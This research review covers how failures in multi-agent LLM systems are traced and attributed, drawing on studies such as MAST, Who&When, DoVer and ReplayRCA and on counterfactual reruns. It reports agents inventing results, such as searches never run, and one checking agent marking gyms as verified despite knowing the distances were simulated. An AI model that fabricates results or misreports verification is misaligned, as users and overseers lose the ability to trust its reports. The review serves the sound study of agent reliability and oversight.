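Much of the later work on traces builds on two resources from 2025. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 traces and drew up MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure that covers flaws in a system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and failures to check the result. Human annotators applied the list consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. The accompanying data set contains more than 1,600 traces. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later used the 14 kinds to guide the errors they planted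 in successful runs. This produced 9,533 failed runs with known causes, and models trained on them became better at identifying the faulty agent.

The other resource, Who&When, is a data set of 184 failed runs. For each run, people named the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. At first, models identified the decisive step with less than 10% accuracy.

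Some of the labels are doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so no single step was decisive. Seven had no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and only 7% of the uncertain ones.

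### What 95 failed runs have in common

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST data. Claude read each trace in full and recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure, any evidence against that mistake, and how the agents responded.

Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done. Claude traced the error to the same step as the human labels in Who&When in 45% of runs. In 42%, it chose an earlier step, often because the mistaken belief was already in the plan before an agent acted on it.

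In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 60 of those runs (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the affected gyms as verified.

The 88% doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the study includes only failed runs. Suppose agents find contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs, act on it in 600 and succeed, and ignore it in 400 and fail. A study of only the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time. For the same reason, successful corrections should be rare in this sample. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and no response fully removed the mistake, but a run where one did might have succeeded and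 been left out of the study.

The study also shows why knowing the name of a failure may not be enough to fix it. Claude assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, but the original mistakes in those runs fell into five kinds.

| Original mistake | Runs | What a reviewer would have needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | Whether the available information justified it |
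| Invented fact or result | 16 | Where the statement came from |
| Corrupted handover between agents | 6 | Whether the task matched the user's request |
| Misread or ignored information | 4 | The original page or tool output |
| Faulty instructions at the start | 2 | Whether the request made sense |

A reviewer that asks for the source of every statement might catch the invented facts, but not an answer to the wrong question. In some runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the question, so the agents that answered never saw the original.

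Sometimes no agent was at fault. The model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the text of the traces, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

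The other findings do depend on it, and nobody has measured how well Claude's records agree with those of human annotators. Most of the tasks were also questions with short answers, so each run had only one outcome to explain. A long report can contain a dozen false claims that began in different places.

Early mistakes may matter less when agents discuss a shared answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Problems with correcting errors and reaching agreement were more common than isolated first-round mistakes, and many problems appeared only after the agents had read each other's answers.

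### From where an error began to what would have prevented it

A trace can show where a false statement first appeared and which agents repeated it, but not what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs, but they didn't add a judge and run the agents again. A judge given the evidence might have overlooked it, just as the agents did.

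Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished trace can't separate a cause from something else that occurred in the same run. They note that failures to check the result, one of MAST's failure groups, are also frequent in successful runs. They propose testing a suspected cause by restoring the system to an earlier point, changing only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and letting it continue.

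Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does something similar. It edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its messages at the suspected step, then reruns the task from there three times. On 63 attempts at the easiest questions, 35% of the diagnoses passed this test, meaning at least two of the three reruns succeeded. Another 24% failed because the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress. Most of the remaining tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. In one failed diagnosis on a harder question, DoVer had blamed an agent for not finding a file that the agent had already opened.

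A rerun may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each correction with a placebo that repeats the agent's original action. If $Y_j$ is 1 when rerun $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the effect of replacing action $a$ with $a'$ is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(a).$$

For example, if four of five reruns succeed with the correction and one of five succeeds with the original action, the effect is 60 percentage points. Canale and Soulis had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated retail office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Grok 4.7 had the highest average effect, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

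A model that was good at explaining failures wasn't necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing runs that it knew had failed, but it was the weakest of five models when it had to watch a run without knowing the outcome and decide whether to replace an action. A reviewer in a pipeline is in much the same position, because it doesn't know in advance whether the draft contains an error.

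Reruns from a saved state can also differ from the original run by chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Although the saved copies were identical, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed the differences, but developers who use a commercial model over the internet may not be able to control its randomness.

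To test whether the searcher's note caused a false sentence in a report, a developer could run the later agents several times with the original note and several times with a corrected one. If the false sentence appears much less often with the corrected note, the note was a cause. If it appears just as often, correcting the searcher alone won't remove it.
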